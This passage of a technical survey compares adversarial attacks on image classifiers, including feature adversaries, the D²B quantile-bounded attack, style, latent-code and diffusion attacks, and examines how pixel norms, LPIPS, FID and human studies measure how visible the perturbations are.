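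Resistance to feature adversaries does not guarantee recognisable metamers. Feather and colleagues compared two modified versions of AlexNet, one with filters that reduce sampling artefacts and one with a first stage modelled on the visual cortex. Both resisted feature adversaries better than the standard AlexNet, but people recognised the filtered version's metamers much more often than the other's. A feature adversary tests whether an image with matching features exists close to a particular photograph, while a metamer is a sample from all the images that match, most of which may be far from any photograph.

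## Ways of keeping a perturbation close to natural data

We have no equation for the data manifold, so an attack cannot directly measure how far an image lies from it. An attack meant to stay near natural data has to use a substitute measure, such as the distance to one photograph or the range of values a neuron takes on the training images. An image can be close to natural data by one of these measures and far from it by another.

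### One photograph and one representation

A pixel budget limits how far an attacked image can move from its source, a single natural image. If no pixel changes by more than ε, the attacked image is also within ε of the manifold of natural images in the l-infinity norm, because the source lies on that manifold. But the budget doesn't restrict the direction of the change. With a budget of 8, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take about 17 whole brightness levels, which allows roughly $10^{3780}$ images. Some of them show the source in slightly different light, but nearly all show it under faint random static.

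A feature adversary also has a pixel budget, and its objective includes the distance to the guide image's representation at a chosen layer. Because the guide is a real photograph, an image that closely matches its representation is close to natural data at that layer. LOTS, by Rozsa and colleagues, allows arbitrary target vectors, which may not resemble the representation of any natural image.

Matching an image's features at a chosen layer still lets the image vary in any way that the layer does not register. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) notes that early network layers, and older hand-designed representations such as SIFT, are largely invertible, so one can reconstruct a picture from its representation. Yet Tatu and colleagues had shown that added noise can give any two images nearly identical SIFT representations. The paper suggests that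 both results can hold because such noise is "very unlikely to occur in natural images". A representation could then identify a picture among natural images, but not once unnatural patterns are also allowed. This explanation is plausible, but the paper does not measure how unlikely the noise is.

### Each neuron's range over the training set

An attack can also limit how far the network's internal activity moves from its values on the source image, and let the pixels change as much as that limit permits. In *Bounded Adversarial Attack on Deep Content Features*, Xu, Tao and Zhang (2022) first tried letting each neuron change by a fixed amount or a fixed share of its range, but the resulting images were very noisy. Unlike pixels, which share one scale on which a step of 8 levels means roughly the same thing everywhere, neurons have different scales, and even for a single neuron the same step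 can matter much more at some values than at others.

Their attack, D²B (Deep Distribution Bounded Attack), measures changes in percentile ranks instead. Let $C_i(y)$ be the share of training images on which neuron $i$ has an activation of $y$ or less. If the neuron's activation on the source is $y_i^{\mathrm{nat}}$, its rank is $C_i(y_i^{\mathrm{nat}})$. Ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the neuron's scale, so a change of 0.1 always means overtaking, or falling behind, a tenth of the training images. The attack sets one allowance $q$ for all neurons (the paper writes it as ε) and requires

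$$\big|C_i(y_i^{\mathrm{adv}})-C_i(y_i^{\mathrm{nat}})\big|\le q.$$

Because $C_i$ never decreases, its inverse turns this limit on ranks into limits on the activation:

$$\mathrm{low}_i=C_i^{-1}\big(\max(C_i(y_i^{\mathrm{nat}})-q,\,0)\big),\qquad \mathrm{high}_i=C_i^{-1}\big(\min(C_i(y_i^{\mathrm{nat}})+q,\,1)\big).$$

The maximum and minimum keep the ranks between 0 and 1. For a neuron whose activations follow a standard normal distribution, an allowance of 10 percentile points gives these limits:

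| Activation on the source | Percentile rank | Permitted activations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | −0.25 to 0.25 |
| 1 | 84.1 | 0.65 to 1.57 |
| 2 | 97.7 | 1.16 and above, without limit |

An activation of 2 is already higher than the neuron's activation on 97.7% of the training images, so no increase can raise its percentile by 10 points. If one estimates $C_i$ by counting training images, the upper limit is the largest activation among them. Xu, Tao and Zhang defend the loose limits at the extremes by arguing that the network is probably insensitive to changes there. This insensitivity may well keep the change hard to see, but it does not keep the neuron near natural data, because the bound is loosest where natural examples are rarest. For example, an activation of 10 would satisfy the bound in the table's last row, although a standard normal neuron would practically never reach it.

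The bound also treats every neuron separately. Suppose two such neurons have a correlation of 0.99, so they almost always rise and fall together. From 0, the bound lets one rise to 0.25 and the other fall to −0.25. Each value is ordinary, but the gap between them is about 3.6 standard deviations from its usual value of zero. In practice, some D²B images had a checkerboard pattern, which the researchers suspect came from ignoring how neighbouring neurons vary together. They added a smoothing term that encourages neighbours to change by similar amounts.

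### Where D²B applies the bound, and how it enforces it

The bound applies at selected points in a network, which the paper calls throttle planes. A plane has to intercept every path from the pixels to the output. For example, a residual network has shortcuts that carry each block's input around the block. When the researchers bounded only the main branch, the changes passed along the shortcut and the images looked unnatural.

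The activations on a plane should also roughly follow a normal distribution. They depart badly from one just after a unit that replaces negative values with zero. Inputs of −0.1 and −5 both give zero there, so the attack could move the unit's input from one to the other without changing the activation on the plane. The two values are still distinct on a plane just before the unit. The bounded network, or reference network, can also differ from the network under attack, and the researchers report that a separate reference network worked best. Closeness to natural data is then measured with a network that the attack is not trying to fool.

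To enforce the limits, D²B adds a penalty for each neuron to the usual loss on the label:

$$L_i = k\left[\frac{\max(y_i^{\mathrm{adv}}-y_i^{\mathrm{nat}},0)}{\mathrm{high}_i-y_i^{\mathrm{nat}}}+\frac{\max(y_i^{\mathrm{nat}}-y_i^{\mathrm{adv}},0)}{y_i^{\mathrm{nat}}-\mathrm{low}_i}\right]^{b}.$$

At most one of the two fractions is above zero, since the activation cannot be both higher and lower than before. The bracket is therefore the share of the permitted distance that the activation has moved. With the researchers' settings of $k = 100{,}000$ and $b = 200$, a neuron whose activation has moved 90% of that distance adds only 0.00007 to the loss. At 95% it adds 3.5, and at 99% about 13,400. Where there is no upper limit, an increase in activation adds nothing to the loss.

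Optimisation methods often enforce limits with a logarithmic barrier, which becomes infinite at the limit and is undefined beyond it. A single step in pixel space can activate a neuron that was at zero and push others past their limits at the same time, which would cause a numerical error with a logarithm. The polynomial penalty stays finite beyond the limit, so the bound is soft. Xu, Tao and Zhang minimise the combined loss with sign-gradient steps, so D²B has the objective of a label attack, a constraint on representations and the step rule of BIM. This is another reason not to treat "feature-space" and "sign-gradient" as opposites.

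Two attacks can rank in opposite orders by pixel distance and by quantile distance. On an ordinary ResNet-50, BIM limited to pixel changes of about 10 levels moved the most affected neuron by 62 to 90 percentile points, depending on the plane. A D²B attack of similar strength moved the most affected neuron by only 24 to 35 points, but changed some pixels by about 28 levels.

### The features of a target class

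A single guide may be an odd example of its class. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, replaced it with a model of the class's features. For each layer $l$ and class $c$ they trained a small auxiliary network, with two hidden layers of 200 units, to tell images of that class from all others using only the activations at that layer. Its output estimates $p(y=c\mid\phi_l(x))$, the probability that an image with those features belongs to the class. The attack then looks for a perturbation $\eta$ that maximises

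$$p\big(y=y_{\mathrm{target}}\mid \phi_l(x+\eta)\big)$$

within a pixel budget of 16. They call it the Feature Distribution Attack, or FDA, the same initials as Ganeshan and colleagues' Feature Disruptive Attack. One variant also lowers the probability of the source's own class. Another adds a reward for moving the representation away from its starting point:

$$p\big(y=y_{\mathrm{target}}\mid \phi_l(x+\eta)\big)+\gamma\,\frac{\lVert\phi_l(x+\eta)-\phi_l(x)\rVert_2}{\lVert\phi_l(x)\rVert_2},$$

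where $\gamma$ is a small constant.

Inkawhich and colleagues describe the aim as making an image look like a sample of another class in feature space. The objective does not quite express this, because it contains a class probability and no density. By Bayes' rule, for features $z$,

$$\frac{p(c\mid z)}{1-p(c\mid z)}=\frac{p(z\mid c)}{p(z\mid \text{not } c)}\cdot\frac{p(c)}{p(\text{not } c)}.$$

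Raising the probability of the target class $c$ requires feature values that are much more common in that class than elsewhere, but these values may be very rare in both. Suppose a layer has a single feature $z$ that follows a normal distribution with variance 1, centred on 1 for the target class and on −1 for everything else, and the two groups are equally large. At $z = 1$, the most typical value for the target class, the probability of that class is 88%. At $z = 5$ it is 99.995%, although the target class produces values near 5 about 3,000 times less often than values near 1. An attack that maximises this probability would therefore push the feature past the values typical of the class.

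Nothing in the objective keeps the representation near those of real images, and the distance term pushes it further away, although the pixel budget and the limited number of steps may restrict how far it moves in practice. A guide image is less flexible, but it provides a target representation that a real photograph produces. Inkawhich and colleagues wanted attacks that transfer to other networks, and for that an exaggerated version of a class might be just as useful as a typical one.

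### Style

The same group that built D²B had earlier made an attack that changes an image's style. Xu, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack*, borrowed a definition of style from work on redrawing photographs in the manner of a painter. The first part of an image network produces a stack of channels, each a map of how strongly some pattern is present at each position. The style of the image is the mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation of each channel $c$ over all positions. Its content is the shape of the map, meaning where the values are high or low relative to that mean. The attack replaces each activation $B_{h,w,c}$ with

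$$e^{\tau^\sigma_c}\,(B_{h,w,c}-\mu_c)+e^{\tau^\mu_c}\,\mu_c,$$

where neither $\tau^\sigma_c$ nor $\tau^\mu_c$ may exceed a fixed size. For attacks without a chosen target label that size is $\ln 1.5$, so the mean and the standard deviation can each grow or shrink by a factor of up to 1.5. For targeted attacks it is $\ln 2$, or a factor of 2.

Suppose a channel has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, and its activation at one position is 7, which is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the attack multiplies both statistics by 1.5, the mean becomes 6, the standard deviation 3 and the activation 10.5, which is still 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The map keeps its spatial pattern, but its overall level and contrast change.

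These changes are made to a representation, but an attacker has to submit an image, so Xu and colleagues trained a decoder, a second network that converts representations into images. They trained it to combine the content of one image with the style of another from the same class, assuming that two images of one class differ mainly in style. This assumption is strictly false, since two photographs of dogs can differ in pose, breed and background, but the decoder takes only the channel statistics from the second image. The attack also feeds the decoded image back into the encoder, and an additional loss penalises any difference between the resulting representation and the intended one. Sign-gradient steps made this loss large, so the researchers used the Adam optimiser with a cap on the size of the gradient.

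The attack limits only the ratio between the new style and the old one, not the pixel distance, and a combination of styles within that limit may not occur in any photograph. A second version is stricter about this, requiring the means and standard deviations to be weighted averages of those of several example images supplied by the attacker.

Xu and colleagues also point out that an ordinary pixel attack fits their general definition of a feature-space attack, with an encoder and decoder that leave their input unchanged. So working in a feature space does not by itself make an attack more natural, which depends on the changes the attacker allows. Conversely, *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (2022) treats the style attack as a conventional l-infinity attack whose variables are $\tau^\mu$ and $\tau^\sigma$ instead of pixels.

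### Latent codes

A generative model can represent whole images, not only their style. A variational autoencoder, for example, has an encoder that compresses an image into a short list of numbers, its latent code, and a decoder that rebuilds the image from the code. An attacker can search over codes instead of pixels, as Stutz and colleagues did in an earlier attack, so that every candidate is an image the decoder can produce. If the decoder produced only natural images, the search would stay on the manifold.

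Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, used the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. Their attack runs as follows:

1. Encode the source $x$ to obtain its code $z_0$, and start the search at $z = z_0$.
2. Decode $z$ into an image.
3. Make four copies of the image, each with a slightly different random resizing and crop, and average a surrogate classifier's loss on the correct label over the copies. This makes the result less dependent on exact pixel positions.
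4. Add up how far each pixel value exceeds a budget of 16/255, and divide by the number of values.
5. Adjust $z$ with Adam so as to raise the classifier's loss and lower the excess, which has a weight of 10.
6. After every tenth step, blur the difference between $z$ and $z_0$ slightly to remove local artefacts.
7. Stop after 150 steps and decode the final code.

This attack enforces its pixel budget only through a weak penalty. If every pixel value overshot the budget by 0.1, or about 25 levels, the total penalty would be 1, which a moderate gain in the classifier's loss can outweigh. Shaar and colleagues report an average signal-to-noise ratio of 22.3 decibels, which corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 20 levels. The typical change is therefore larger than the nominal maximum of 16. Encoding and decoding an image without any attack already produces a root-mean-square change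 of about 13 levels.

The decoder does not keep the images natural either. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two sets of images by the statistics of their representations in a standard network, and lower values mean more similar sets. Images that the researchers had only encoded and decoded had an FID of 34.6. The FID was 96.9 after the full attack, and 122 or more when they optimised the code without the blurring or the pixel penalty. Some of this increase may come from the attack's effect on the network's features rather than from visible changes, because FID relies on an Inception network and the attack fooled a version of Inception in 83% of cases. But people also noticed the changes in a small study, where eight participants judged 91.5% of clean images to be unmodified and only 19% of the attacked ones.

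The decoder was trained on codes that real images produce, but it will also turn other codes into images. It can therefore output images that don't look like natural data. An adversarial search is good at finding these images because moving to codes that no real image produces can help the attack succeed.

### Diffusion models

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at a time until an image appears. An attacker can intervene at many points in this process, and the denoising that follows tends to pull the image back towards something natural. In *ScoreAdv*, Huang and Tang (2025) let the model denoise towards the true label, say "dog". After each denoising step, they nudge the unfinished image to raise the classifier's probability for the target label, say "car". They can also blend in the important regions of a reference photograph. Once the image is complete,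 they adjust the initial noise using the classifier's gradient and start again, for three rounds in all.

This attack needs no source image, so there may be no original to measure pixel distance from. The claim that the result shows a dog is based on the label given to the generator, and a person has to confirm it.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, set out a formula that connects such methods to the first attacks in the field. It treats adversarial examples as samples from a distribution

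$$p_{\mathrm{adv}}(x)\;\propto\; e^{-c\,L(x,\,y_{\mathrm{target}})}\cdot e^{-d(x,\,x_s)}.$$

The first factor is larger for images that the classifier assigns to the target class, and the second is larger for images close to the source. Taking the logarithm shows that the most probable image minimises $d(x,x_s)+c\,L(x,y_{\mathrm{target}})$, which is essentially the problem that Szegedy and colleagues solved with an l2 distance. A diffusion attack replaces the distance factor with a model that reconstructs the source by denoising, so an image counts as close if it is a likely reconstruction of the source.

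Some versions of the attack that Chen and colleagues build on this idea take sign-gradient steps in the latent space, with a limit on each update but none on the final pixels. They warn that steering the generator strongly towards a competing class can add visible features of that class. Beyond some point the image actually shows something else and is no longer an adversarial example.

### A black corner and a recoloured wall

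An edit can stay within a pixel budget and still move an image outside the data's support, the set of images that the data source can produce. Suppose the top left pixel is black in every image in a collection of handwritten digits, and that pixel is raised by 8 levels in one of them. The change is well within a pixel budget of 35, and nobody would see it. But the edited image is outside the support, and one line of code that checks the corner would detect it.

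The edit could also affect the network. In a fully connected first layer, the gradient for a weight is proportional to the pixel it multiplies, so if a pixel is always zero in the training data, its weights stay at their random initial values (unless a penalty on large weights shrinks them). Training therefore hasn't shaped how the network responds when that pixel is nonzero. FGSM still changes the pixel by the full amount allowed, unless the loss gradient with respect to that pixel is exactly zero.

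The second edit changes a white wall to blue in a photograph of a room. Thousands of pixels change by 100 levels or more, which exceeds any usual perturbation budget. But many rooms have blue walls, so the result may be an ordinary photograph.

| Measure of closeness | Corner pixel raised by 8 levels | White wall turned blue |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance to the original | Close | Far |
| Distance to the original's representation | Close, if the layer barely responds to the corner | Depends on how strongly the layer registers colour |
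| Quantile bound on each neuron | Close at most deep planes | Probably far at early planes, perhaps close at deep ones |
| Probability of the correct class | High, if the auxiliary network ignores the corner | High, if it ignores wall colour |
| Bound on style | Not a change of style | Close, if the channel statistics change little enough |
| Likelihood under a good generative model | Far | Close |

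Only the last measure gives the right answer in both cases, but it assumes a good generative model, which is almost the same as assuming that the manifold is known. A quantile bound on the pixels would also detect a change to the corner pixel, because that pixel is always zero in the data and so its lower and upper limits are both zero. D²B applies its bound deeper in the network, where many neurons combine the corner pixel with the rest of the image.

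Recolouring does not guarantee a natural result, because a banana or a face, unlike a wall, looks natural in only some colours. Huang and Tang tested an existing attack called Natural Color Fool, which chooses new colours from a library of realistic ones. Its signal-to-noise ratio of 15.0 decibels corresponds to a typical pixel change of about 45 levels, compared with 16 for PGD. Despite this larger change, its FID score was 70.9, close to PGD's 72.7, so its images were about as natural as PGD's by this measure.

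### The senses in which a feature adversary is natural

The original feature adversary is close to natural data in two of these senses. Its pixels are within ε of a natural photograph, which the constraint guarantees. Its representation at the chosen layer is also close to that of another natural photograph, though the objective only encourages this and doesn't guarantee it. The match is much closer at late layers than at early ones.

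The feature-adversary attack of Sabour and colleagues keeps the pixels near the source image while moving the internal activity all the way to that of the guide image. It does not satisfy a D²B-style bound around the source, nor is it meant to, since that bound keeps the internal activity near the source's and lets the pixels move. The attack also uses no class model or generator. Within the pixel budget, nothing discourages patterns that no camera would record, so the optimiser can brighten a black corner as freely as FGSM can.

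Sabour and colleagues find nothing obviously wrong with the representations except that they do not match what a person sees in the image. For example, an adversarial image may have pixels close to those of a real car and features close to those of a real dog, but an unaltered photograph that looks like the car would not normally produce the dog's features. A detector that compared the pixels with the features might therefore find the mismatch, even though each looks natural separately.

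## Success and visibility on the network under attack

Any attack can fool a network if it is allowed to change the image enough. With no limit, an attacker could replace a photograph of a dog with one of a car, and the new label would be correct. A success rate therefore means little without a measure of how visible the changes are. Comparing two attacks requires holding either success or visibility equal and comparing the other.

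Researchers usually try to make attacks equally visible by giving them the same pixel budget. Sabour and colleagues limited feature adversaries with the same kind of budget as sign-gradient attacks, and judged by inspection whether the changes were visible. Later studies asked hundreds of people instead, and found that pixel distance is a poor guide for comparing the visibility of different kinds of attack.

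### Degrees of success

An untargeted attack succeeds if the network assigns any wrong label. This can be easy to achieve on ImageNet, where more than a hundred of the thousand classes are dog breeds and a network can err by naming a similar breed. Xu and colleagues, who built the D²B attack, used a stricter rule that required the correct label to drop out of the network's top five. A targeted attack must produce a particular label. Feature adversaries usually receive the guide's label, so it makes sense to score them as targeted attacks.

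Against an ordinary network, most strong attacks succeed nearly every time, and success rates no longer separate them. Xu and colleagues therefore also measured a confidence margin,

$$m = s_t(x)-\max_{i\neq t}s_i(x),$$

where $s_i(x)$ is the score for class $i$ before the network converts its scores into probabilities, and $t$ is the target class. The margin is positive when the attack succeeds. Because the conversion is exponential, the target label is $e^m$ times as probable as its closest rival, which at a margin of 5 is already about 150 times. Some attacks in their comparison reached margins of 80, so most of that margin had no effect on the label. It measures how far an attack can push past the point of success, which might matter if something later weakens the perturbation. Margins from different networks are not comparable either, because the networks' scores have different scales.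 The same BIM attack reached 82 on ResNet-50 and 48 on MobileNet.

The choice of starting images also affects the success rate. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), a protocol for testing whether people notice an attack, used only photographs that the network already labelled correctly. Otherwise the success rate would include errors that the network would have made without the attack.

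### Measures of visibility

The simplest measures of visibility compare pixels. Besides the l-infinity and l2 norms, many papers report the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which restates the l2 norm on a logarithmic scale. If the root-mean-square change is $r$ brightness levels, the PSNR is $20\log_{10}(255/r)$ decibels, so 30 decibels means a typical change of about 8 levels and 20 decibels means about 25. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches, and equals 1 for identical images.

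Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used a learned distance called LPIPS. It runs both images through a network and compares their activations at every layer:

$$d(x,x')=\lVert\hat\phi(x)-\hat\phi(x')\rVert_2.$$

Here $\hat\phi$ collects the activations of all the layers, with the activations at each image position scaled to length 1 and each layer then divided by the square root of its number of positions. The division keeps early layers, which have many positions, from dominating the total.

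LPIPS is thus a distance between representations, much like the one that a feature adversary minimises, which makes it an awkward measure for these attacks. An attack on a layer that LPIPS includes will raise the LPIPS distance from the source by design, even if people see no change. Calculating LPIPS on a separate network should reduce the problem, but any perturbation that also affects that network will still raise the distance.

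Experiments with people avoid this difficulty, but their percentages are not interchangeable because the tasks differ. Viewers may have to say whether two images are the same, pick the altered image from a pair, judge a single image as original or modified, or rate it on a scale. In the user study of the Latent Transfer Attack, Shaar and colleagues showed people one image at a time. The viewers judged 57.0% of the images from DiffAttack, an attack that uses a diffusion model, to be original, compared with 91.5% of clean images. The proper baseline is the figure for clean images, not the 50% that guessing would give.

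Signal detection theory allows a rough conversion between the tasks. Suppose the strength of a viewer's impression that an image was tampered with follows a bell curve, with the same width for clean and attacked images. The rates of 91.5% and 57.0% then imply that a viewer who saw one image of each kind would pick the attacked one about 80% of the time. How detectable an attack seems can therefore depend heavily on the test used.

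### Where norms and human vision disagree

*Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) argues that a small pixel norm may be neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. *Towards Imperceptible Query-limited Adversarial Attacks with Perceptual Feature Fidelity Loss* (Quan, Guo and Srivastava, 2021) illustrates the point by adding two patterns of noise to the same photograph. Both have a PSNR of 19.46 decibels, a typical pixel change of about 27 levels. Noise spread evenly makes the picture look grainy, while noise concentrated where the picture already has fine detail leaves it looking much cleaner.

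This is a single demonstration, but it agrees with a common observation in image processing that people notice distortion more in smooth regions than in busy textures. It also suggests a weakness of sign steps. FGSM changes a patch of clear sky by as much as a patch of leaves, although the change is easier to see in the sky.

Laidlaw and colleagues cite a study with human viewers by Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), which found that limits on pixel norms approximate human perception poorly. They then ran their own study, in which participants saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and another image for a second, then said whether the two images were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs from seven attacks, each at three strengths. Participants called identical images different only 4.1% of the time.

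The average LPIPS distance for each attack and strength, computed from an ordinary AlexNet's activations, correlated closely with the share of "different" answers (r = 0.94). Even LPIPS distances computed from an untrained network correlated better than l2 distance. Among attacks with simpler limits, those with an l2 limit were the strongest relative to their visibility, ahead of those with an l-infinity limit. But Laidlaw and colleagues tested each attack on a network trained to resist it, so the ranking also reflects the quality of the defences.

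The 0.94 correlation is between averages, so it does not show that LPIPS can predict whether people will notice the change in a particular image. Fazlija and colleagues compared human ratings of individual images with 15 measures, including PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS. The best overall was TOPIQ, a newer quality score, whose rank correlation with human ratings was 0.46 for one colour attack but between −0.06 and 0.14 for three other attacks. Some of the difference from the earlier result is expected, because images from one attack vary less in visibility than images from seven attacks at three strengths. Still, such scores are not reliable enough to certify a single adversarial image as invisible.

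### The D²B comparison

Xu and colleagues give the most detailed comparison of success and visibility. They compare eight attacks, including BIM and their own D²B, which limits how far each neuron moves in percentile rank instead of limiting the pixels. The other six are the group's earlier style attack, a semantic attack on colour and texture, a spatial attack that shifts pixels, a sparse attack, a "hot-cold" attack limited by SSIM, and a latent attack that first optimises internal activations and then the image. They chose BIM over PGD because they found that PGD's random start made the noise considerably more visible and raised success only slightly.

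The study covered 37 settings of these attacks, with 100 images for each, or 3,700 in all. The 252 participants saw an image and its attacked version for 2.5 seconds each, then chose the one that looked unreal. Three people judged each pair. If viewers cannot tell the difference, they should take the attacked image for the real one half the time.

On an ordinary ResNet-50, the attacks were targeted. Some of the results were:

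| Attack | Success | Attacked image taken for real | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM, ε ≈ 2.5 levels | 100% | 50% | 0.99 |
| BIM, ε ≈ 5 levels (BIM2) | 100% | 45% | 0.96 |
| BIM, ε ≈ 10 levels (BIM4) | 100% | 27% | 0.88 |
| BIM, ε ≈ 20 levels | 100% | 9% | 0.73 |
| D²B20 | 100% | 49% | 0.97 |
| D²B40 | 100% | 39% | 0.96 |
| Style attack, shallower layer | 69% | 37% | 0.77 |
| Style attack, deeper layer | 97% | 12% | 0.65 |
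| Spatial attack, stronger setting | 100% | 9% | 0.80 |
| Hot-cold attack, stricter limit | 0% | 31% | 0.93 |

The number after "D²B" is the most each neuron may change, as a percentage of the average change that BIM4 caused. In D²B40, for example, each neuron may change by at most 40% of that average.

If success means only getting the chosen label, BIM always succeeded with a budget of about 2.5 levels, and viewers could not distinguish its images from the originals. D²B20 did equally well. SSIM cannot rank attacks of different kinds, as the table shows. The hot-cold attack scored 0.93 and the milder style attack 0.77, but viewers took the style attack's images for real slightly more often.

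D²B has an advantage only at large confidence margins. D²B40 and BIM4 reached margins of 80.06 and 81.91, close enough to compare their visibility fairly. Viewers took the D²B40 image for the real one in 39% of pairs, compared with 27% for BIM4. With 300 judgements per setting, each percentage has a standard error of about 3 points, or somewhat more if viewers or images differ systematically, so the difference is probably real. But the paper's main text gives 43% for D²B40, and the more aggressive D²B50 also scored 43%, so gaps of a few points in this study are not meaningful.

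The two attacks distributed their changes quite differently:

| Attack on ResNet-50 | Margin | l2 distance | Largest pixel change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM4 | 81.91 | 10.81 | 0.04 |
| D²B40 | 80.06 | 7.88 | 0.11 |

BIM4's l2 distance of 10.81 corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 7 levels for an image of the usual ImageNet size. Its largest change is 10, so most pixels have moved much of the way to the limit. D²B40 has a root-mean-square change of about 5 levels and a largest change of 28, because it barely changes much of the image and changes a few places heavily. Xu and colleagues observe that those places tend to follow shapes and textures already in the photograph, where changes are harder to see, as Quan and colleagues' example suggests. An l-infinity limit rules out such a perturbation even though its l2 distance is smaller than BIM4's.

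How natural D²B images look also depends on the smoothing term that discourages checkerboard patterns. In a version that measured the neurons' changes on a VGG network, viewers took the mildest images for real 50% of the time with this term and 13% without it.

### An adversarially trained target

The difference between D²B and BIM was much larger on an adversarially trained ResNet-152. The attacks on this network were untargeted because targeted ones would have been too difficult. D²B40 succeeded on 97% of images, and viewers took its images for real 36% of the time. BIM2's perturbations were about as hard to see, but the attack succeeded on only 37% of images. Raising BIM's budget to 10 levels increased its success to 58%. One setting of the semantic attack succeeded every time, but viewers took its images for real in only 4% of pairs.

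Xu and colleagues conclude that existing adversarial training has little effect on D²B. This fairly describes the success rates, but it does not show that the defence failed at what it was trained to do. Adversarial training prepares a network for perturbations within a particular pixel budget, and D²B40's perturbations far exceed any usual one. On this network, D²B40 changed some pixels by 0.22, or about 56 levels, while BIM2 could change none by more than 5. Even D²B40's root-mean-square change, about 14 levels, was nearly three times BIM2's maximum.

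The paper credits the network to Xie and colleagues (2019) but does not state the budget used in its training. The conclusion does not depend much on the exact budget. The network that Fazlija and colleagues attacked was trained with a budget of 4 levels, and 8 is common, but even the mildest D²B setting, with 61% success, changed some pixels by 28 levels. The comparison therefore shows that training on small pixel changes does not protect against some large ones that are about as hard for people to see.

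The defence also had some effect on D²B. With nearly the same limits on the neurons, D²B40's l2 distance was 7.88 on the ordinary network and 21.84 on the adversarially trained network, even though the second attack was untargeted and therefore easier.

Laidlaw and colleagues found the same kind of gap with attacks they had calibrated to be similarly visible. A ResNet-50 trained against l-infinity attacks on a hundred ImageNet classes had 55.7% accuracy under those attacks, 3.7% under l2 attacks and 0.0% under an attack limited by LPIPS. A network trained on LPIPS-limited perturbations correctly classified 32.5% of images no matter which of five attacks it had not trained on was used, compared with 0.5% for the l-infinity network. But its accuracy on clean images was 72.6%, compared with 81.7% for the l-infinity network, and the strongest LPIPS-limited attack still reduced its accuracy to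 2.4%.

### Colour and diffusion attacks

Researchers who propose attacks without a pixel budget often claim that people will not notice them. Fazlija and colleagues tested six such attacks, three that change colours and three that use diffusion models. Each of their 346 participants rated 50 real photographs and 50 images from one attack on a five-point scale, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Participants first had to pass a colour-blindness test and show that they could recognise obvious edits. Checks during the study excluded people who were not paying attention.

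Some earlier studies tested only whether viewers could tell the images apart, but such a study may find no significant difference just because it had too few viewers. Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test, which an attack passes only if the data rule out an average difference of more than 0.2 points. They based this margin on how much the ratings of real photographs varied in the first three experiments.

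| Attack | Type | Success | Mean rating, attacked images | Mean rating, real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Colour | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | Colour | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| Natural Color Fool | Colour | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 |

All six attacks failed the equivalence test. That alone doesn't prove a difference, but the average ratings were between 1.1 and 2.7 points apart, far more than 0.2. The most successful attack, Natural Color Fool, was also the most visible. AdvPP was the hardest to notice and succeeded least often. Participants who saw its images also gave lower ratings to real photographs, which suggests that the images made them less sure of what they were seeing.

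AdvPP's visibility result may be biased in its favor. Viewers saw only successful attacks, and AdvPP succeeded on about 240 of the 2,966 photographs, possibly those that needed the smallest changes. An attack that succeeds more often also includes photographs that are harder to attack, so its average visibility comes from a different set of images.

The attacks were tested on a ResNet-50 that had undergone adversarial training, which makes a network harder to fool. Fazlija and colleagues note that the colour changes were more obvious than in the samples from the attacks' own papers. They suggest that the original authors may have chosen flattering samples, or that the more robust network required heavier edits. The six attacks might be harder to see on an ordinary network. None of them is a sign-gradient attack or a feature adversary, so the study provides no direct evidence about either.

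The study casts doubt on the Fréchet inception distance, on which Natural Color Fool and PGD scored about the same in Huang and Tang's tests. Using features from a newer network, Fazlija and colleagues got a Fréchet distance of 147 for Natural Color Fool and 1,865 for AdvPP. Lower values are supposed to be better, but human viewers ranked the two in the opposite order. Sample size may explain part of this disagreement, because small samples inflate Fréchet distances and Natural Color Fool had over ten times as many successful images as AdvPP. That sensitivity to sample size is another reason not to use the measure to compare attacks with different success rates.

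GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, also served as a cheap substitute for human raters. It rated about 90% of the images from the three colour attacks and DiffAttack negatively, but only 29% of those from AdvPP.

### Two different results for DiffAttack

DiffAttack looks much better in Shaar and colleagues' study, where viewers judged its images to be original 57.0% of the time. The rate was 19.2% for GI-FGSM, an iterated sign-gradient attack, 11.5% for P2FA, which works on features, and 19.0% for the researchers' own Latent Transfer Attack. Only eight people took part, and the researchers treat the result as a rough indication. DiffAttack's lead is large enough to take seriously, but the study is too small to rank the other three reliably.

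Viewers in both studies could distinguish DiffAttack's images from clean ones, but the size of the effect differed. The target network may be one reason, since Shaar and colleagues computed their attacks on ordinary networks, which take smaller changes to fool. Their participants also answered a yes-or-no question without the screening that Fazlija and colleagues used.

Pixel distance again puts DiffAttack and GI-FGSM in the wrong order. For images computed on ResNet-50, DiffAttack changed the pixels more, with a PSNR of 23.3 decibels against 25.9 for GI-FGSM (typical changes of about 17 and 13 levels), but its images looked original three times as often. LPIPS ranked these two correctly, at 0.12 for DiffAttack and 0.32 for GI-FGSM. It did less well on the remaining attacks. P2FA scored 0.23, closer to the original than GI-FGSM, although viewers spotted P2FA more often.

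### How visible is a small pixel budget?

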